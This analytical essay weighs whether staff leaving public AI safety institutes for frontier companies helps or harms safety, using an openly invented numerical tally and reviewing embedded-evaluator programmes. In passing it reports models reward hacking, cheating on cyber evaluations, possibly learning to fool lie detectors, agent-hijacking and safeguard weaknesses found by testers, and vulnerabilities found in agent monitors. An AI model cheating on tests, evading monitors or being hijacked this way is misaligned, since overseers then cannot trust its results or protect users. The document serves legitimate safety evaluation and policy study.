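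The people Barber and Denain interviewed named reward hacking as a top concern. An alumnus who catches it keeps the company from trusting a false result or releasing a model that has learned to cheat. The same work makes training more effective, because the model then has to earn its rewards through real ability. There is a strong case that this skill is useful for safety despite the high risk that it speeds up capabilities, and it is hard to see how a company could get one benefit without the other.

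How much a hard test adds to safety or to capabilities depends mostly on its subject. A test of software engineering or AI research gives a company a target it will want to reach. The ability to help someone make a pathogen gives the company much less to sell, and the company is more likely to lack the specialists to write a test for it. An alumnus who designs biological tests therefore probably adds more to safety, and less to capabilities, than one who designs coding tests.

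Drawing out a model's full ability is close to ordinary product development. Engineers at companies also give models better tools and more time, because customers want the results. An alumnus's findings would mostly help the company use an existing model better, unless it trained the next model on the existing one's successful attempts.

Understanding a model's internal workings could help engineers find out why a training run went wrong, though this route is less direct than supplying the tasks. Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so they have no correlation for it. A participant in the RLHF discussion raised a different danger, that a model rewarded for satisfying a lie detector that reads its internal activity may learn to fool the detector. That would make the model harder to check without making it more capable.

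Testing safeguards carries the least risk of speeding up capabilities. An alumnus who finds a jailbreak helps the company make its model refuse dangerous requests, which does little for the model's other abilities. Better safeguards could still allow the company to release the model earlier.

Tomek Korbak works on monitoring agents for misbehaviour at OpenAI, which is closer to testing safeguards than to building training tasks. This work would contribute more to capabilities if OpenAI repaired its training environments in response to cheating its monitors caught.

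## What the public lab adds or takes away on balance

An alumnus who does only useful safety work at a company may still add little, because the company might otherwise have hired someone just as good. The alumnus might also have joined the company without working at a public lab first. Counting alumni at companies doesn't account for either possibility, so it doesn't measure the lab's effect.

### Who would have joined anyway

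Tomek Korbak had already worked at Anthropic before he joined the UK institute, so he might well have ended up at OpenAI without it. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, chose it over a tech job in San Francisco after Harvard, according to The Indian Express. If he moved to a company now, the institute would have delayed his arrival and contributed only what he learned there. The institute also hires from British intelligence agencies and universities. A former intelligence officer would have been less likely to join a frontier company without the institute, so it would deserve more of the credit or blame if one did.

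Companies usually have other applicants too. In a simple model of a labour market, one more qualified person raises total employment by

*d* / (*d* + *s*)

people, where *d* is how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay and *s* is how strongly the supply of workers does. If the two are equal, the newcomer adds half a person, because somebody else takes a different kind of job. If a company has a fixed number of posts, *d* is zero and the newcomer adds nobody. If specialists are so scarce that higher pay attracts hardly any more of them, the newcomer adds almost a whole person.

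Capabilities jobs are probably easier to fill than safety jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, repeats a film's estimate that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. The safety figure looks much too low, since the UK institute alone has more than 100 technical staff, but capabilities teams still recruit from a far larger pool.

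### A tally with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented because too few departures are known to supply real ones. Suppose a public lab has 100 technical staff and 20 leave in a year. Eight join frontier companies, six in safety jobs and two in capabilities jobs. The companies could have filled half of the safety jobs and 90% of the capabilities jobs equally well with other people. The moves therefore add three people to safety work and 0.2 to capabilities work.

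The lab takes six months to replace each person, so it loses four person-years of work from the eight departures. If a year of capabilities work does as much harm as a year of safety work does good, the balance after one year is 3 − 0.2 − 4, a loss of 1.2 person-years. But the lab loses those four person-years only once, while the alumni may stay at the companies for years. If they stay, the moves break even after about 17 months and produce a gain of 1.6 person-years after two years.

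Safety work may also spill over into capabilities, for example when a company trains a model on tasks that an alumnus built to test it. If *k* is the amount of capabilities work that comes with each unit of safety work, the balance after *T* years is

*T* × [*S*(1 − *k*) − *C*] − *V*

where *S* is the net addition to safety (3), *C* the net addition to capabilities (0.2) and *V* the lab's loss (4). The spillover applies only to the three additional people, since equally good replacements in the other three posts would have caused the same amount.

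The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Balance after one year | Balance after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | +1.6 |
| Companies could have filled 25% of the safety posts equally well | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Companies could have filled 75% of them | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Companies could have filled only 50% of the capabilities posts | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Four people take safety jobs and four take capabilities jobs | −2.4 | −0.8 |
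| The lab replaces people in three months | +0.8 | +3.6 |
| The lab takes a year to replace them | −5.2 | −2.4 |
| Spillover is 20% | −1.8 | +0.4 |
| Spillover is 50% | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Sixteen people join companies, in the same proportions | −2.4 | +3.2 |

When more people move, the gain or loss gets larger, but a gain never becomes a loss or a loss a gain. The length of the vacancies matters far more, and the lab can influence it. If the replacements are inexperienced and each works at half strength for the first six months, the lab loses another two person-years, and the two-year gain of 1.6 becomes a loss of 0.4.

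Staying longer at a company helps only if the alumni do more good than harm there each year. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing dangerously fast may believe that a year of capabilities work does several times as much harm as a year of safety work does good. With 20% spillover, the moves add 0.8 person-years of capabilities work a year, against three of safety work. If a year of capabilities work is given more than 3.75 times the weight of a year of safety work, the alumni do net harm each year, and staying longer adds to it. People who agree about vacancies and job titles can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about this weight.

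These sums apply to a public lab that already exists. To judge the lab as a whole, we have to compare it with having no lab. If all 20 leavers' posts stay empty for six months, the lab's 100 posts produce 90 person-years of work a year. Suppose that without the lab, 40 of its staff would be doing equally useful safety work elsewhere, and that nobody does that work now. The lab then adds 50 person-years a year. Alumni at companies add at most 2.8 person-years in their first year, or 14 a year if eight people move every year and each stays for five. So the case for or against a public lab depends mostly on its own work, including what companies learn from that work without hiring anyone.

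### Software, published findings and joint tests

The UK institute released Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations, in April 2024. UK AISI says Inspect has tools for writing prompts, letting models use other software, holding longer conversations and having one model grade another's answers. The institute later added Inspect Evals, which contains dozens of ready-made tests, and ControlArena, a library for experiments on AI control. In June 2026 it published more of its testing software with an *Engineering Playbook*.

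Other testers do use Inspect. Around the start of 2026, METR moved its set of tasks to Inspect from software it had built itself. The Inspect Evals collection also includes versions of Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities. These examples don't show how often frontier companies run Inspect on unreleased models. Download counts wouldn't be a reliable measure either, since automated systems can download the same software many times a day.

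The institute has also begun to write down some of what testers used to learn mainly from one another. It has published a protocol for elicitation experiments, and its *optstop* software continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable. Both make it easier for companies to do without alumni and for the institute to train replacements for staff who leave. But *optstop* addresses only statistical uncertainty, so testers still need tacit knowledge.

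Published findings can spread good practice too. According to UK AISI, raising the limit on the computing power an agent can use during a test changes which tasks it can solve and how fast frontier AI appears to be improving. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Company testers can act on both findings without permission, but outsiders will seldom know whether they have.

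Joint testing leaves better evidence. In their first joint evaluation of a model before release, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and software development abilities, and for how well its safeguards held. They published their report four weeks after Anthropic released the model, too late for readers to use it to argue for a delay.

Later tests led to changes in the companies' products. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises what the companies reported in October 2025. The US centre found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf. In certain conditions, an attacker could control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. Testers got the attack to work about half the time by combining ordinary security flaws with tricks that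 hijack the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and an alumnus on its staff probably could not have got a faster response.

The UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led OpenAI to change its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. At Anthropic, the two institutes attacked several versions of the filters that protect Claude from misuse, and the company changed the filters' design. Whittaker credits deep access and long engagement for the speed of these results. The companies wrote these accounts and had good reason to present the collaboration as a success. Still, the accounts describe specific repairs, and no one has documented as much for an alumnus at a company.

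Outside testers can also see models earlier than before. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades companies on safety, that it had given assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. The assessors it named were METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two public labs. Some of this testing would therefore have happened without any public lab, although the other three organisations may have less access to government specialists.

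Reviewers can challenge a company's reasoning as well as its software. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing. An employee could make the same criticism in a meeting, but the public would probably not hear about it.

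### How far the embedded evaluator pledge has gone

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access close to an employee's, but answers to another organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to accept such evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them partly on the grounds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself.

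Embedding evaluators in a company comes close to what supporters hope alumni will achieve. Alumni can argue for safety norms as colleagues, but they may own shares in the company and usually cannot publish what happens inside it. Embedded evaluators have no say in the company's decisions, but they can tell outsiders how those decisions were made if their agreement allows it.

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Tom's Guide points out that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

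Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the original promise. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six team members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

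OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 22 September, it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

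Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Other terms are more restrictive. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

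Critics say the arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article lists mostly come from the organisations' own announcements.

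| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | NDTV |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish | NDTV |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' control | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who lack pre-approval | NPR |
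| OpenAI | METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed | Mother Jones |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers | Mother Jones |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | ITPro |

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work. METR has stronger publication rights at Anthropic than SecureBio does, so readers can't infer much about an evaluator's independence from the label "embedded evaluator".

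None of the organisations in the table is a public lab. If these programmes grow, they may reduce the need for alumni inside companies, but they may also take more staff from the public labs. Accenture alone has promised to spend at least $200 million a year on average, more than twice the UK institute's annual budget. Evaluators will need people who can test frontier models, and the public labs are an obvious place to recruit them.

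### Which skills to teach and whom to hire

A public lab can reduce spillover by choosing what its staff learn. Testing safeguards probably contributes less to capabilities than building tasks for AI agents, so a lab could have more of its staff test safeguards. In the invented example, cutting spillover from 50% to 20% turns a two-year loss of 1.4 person-years into a gain of 0.4. But the lab needs good agent tasks for its own tests, and it would be foolish to test models badly just to make its staff less useful to a future employer. It could instead have more than one person learn each important skill, so that departures disrupt its work less.

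Whom the lab hires affects how many of its alumni would have joined companies anyway. If it recruits someone from a company's safety team who later goes back, the public may gain a few years of good work, but the company's safety team only regains a person it lost. A biologist who would otherwise have stayed at a university is more likely to be an addition to the field. Such recruits may need more training in AI, and some may leave before they have done enough work to justify it.

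How long posts stay empty also depends on who the institute can recruit. UK AISI says it can hire from a wide pool, because technical jobs are open to people of almost any nationality and it can sponsor their visas. Its *Careers* page recently listed no open technical roles. If the institute is fully staffed and has good candidates in reserve, it may replace the next leaver quickly. If it has stopped hiring, the post could stay empty for much longer than six months.

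A longer notice period might do more than any change in recruitment. If staff gave six months' notice and the lab found replacements before they left, there would be no vacancies, and the invented example would show a gain of 2.8 person-years after one year. Some staff couldn't agree to that because the companies hiring them may be unwilling to wait. Even three months' notice would help if the lab started recruiting at once.

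### Secondments and routes back

In a secondment, the lab knows when the person will return. Suppose the lab sends eight testers to companies for six months each, to do work the companies would not otherwise have done. The lab loses four person-years and the companies gain four, so the net change is zero, not counting what the testers bring back. That is better than the net loss of 1.2 person-years over one year when eight people resign, but worse than the net gain of 1.6 over two years. Secondments therefore suit short, well-defined tasks better than a long effort to change how a company makes decisions.

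METR's visits to companies suggest what a short posting can achieve. METR says that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from the research group Redwood also found new weaknesses. Together the exercises took about nine person-weeks. Neither tested what the companies' own staff could have found in that time.

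Secondments from a public lab to a company would raise harder questions of confidentiality. Someone who had tested an unreleased OpenAI model would still know its weaknesses when they joined Anthropic. The lab would have to decide which projects each secondee could work on, both at the company and after returning. Staff exchanges between the British and American institutes avoid most of the problem of commercial confidentiality.

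Giving people who have resigned a way to return would also shorten vacancies. If returning alumni could immediately fill two of the eight empty posts, the lab would lose three person-years instead of four. An advisory role, like the one Geoffrey Irving planned to keep, takes less of an alumnus's time than a full job, but it doesn't fill a post.

Security rules can make it hard for alumni to return. UK AISI says some roles need vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or at least ten for the highest level. An alumnus who spent three years at a company in San Francisco might no longer qualify for the same job. The lab could keep some posts open to people without clearance, or ask whether alumni's earlier service could count. In the United States, politics may be a greater obstacle, as Collin Burns's removal showed.

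### Service obligations

A government can also require people to stay in return for training. The CyberCorps scholarship, which the US National Science Foundation runs, pays tuition and a stipend to cybersecurity students for up to three years. They must then work in a government cybersecurity job for as long as the scholarship lasted, or repay the money as a loan. The programme has reported placing more than nine in ten of its graduates in government.

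That figure shows that the obligation gets people into government, but not how many would have gone anyway or how many stayed once they were free to leave. The scheme also depends on the government having jobs to offer. When the Trump administration froze federal hiring and cut staff in 2025, many scholars could not find a qualifying post and risked large debts.

An obligation to stay would reduce the number of people who leave early and make departures more predictable. Only the predictability would shorten vacancies, because the lab could start looking for replacements before people left. Keeping people longer would also let the lab recover more of what it spent on training them, but it would delay any benefit they would bring to a company. An obligation could also deter good applicants, who already accept much lower pay to join. It would be fairer to ask it of students whose doctorates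 the state had paid for than of a researcher who arrived from OpenAI already trained.

### Tracking where people go

A public lab could collect most of the inputs in the tally. It could ask everyone who leaves for their new employer, team and main tasks, since job titles alone wouldn't be enough, and ask again after one year and after three years. CyberCorps scholars have to document their employment every year as a condition of their award, so such reporting is feasible, but a lab without a similar requirement would have to rely on goodwill.

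The hardest input to measure is whom the company would have hired instead. Alumni rarely know who else applied. A public lab could ask companies, in confidence, whether they had another acceptable candidate and how long the post had been open. Hiring managers might exaggerate how special their recruits were, but a post that had stayed empty for a year would be some evidence that few people could fill it. The lab could also find out whether companies filled the posts that its staff turned down to stay at the lab.

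With eight people joining companies each year, one person changing jobs would move the share in safety work by 12.5 percentage points. The lab would need to combine several years of data to see a trend, and publishing only the combined results would also make individuals harder to identify. It should also report how many leavers it could not reach. The lab could measure how long each post stayed empty from its own records, without relying on a survey.
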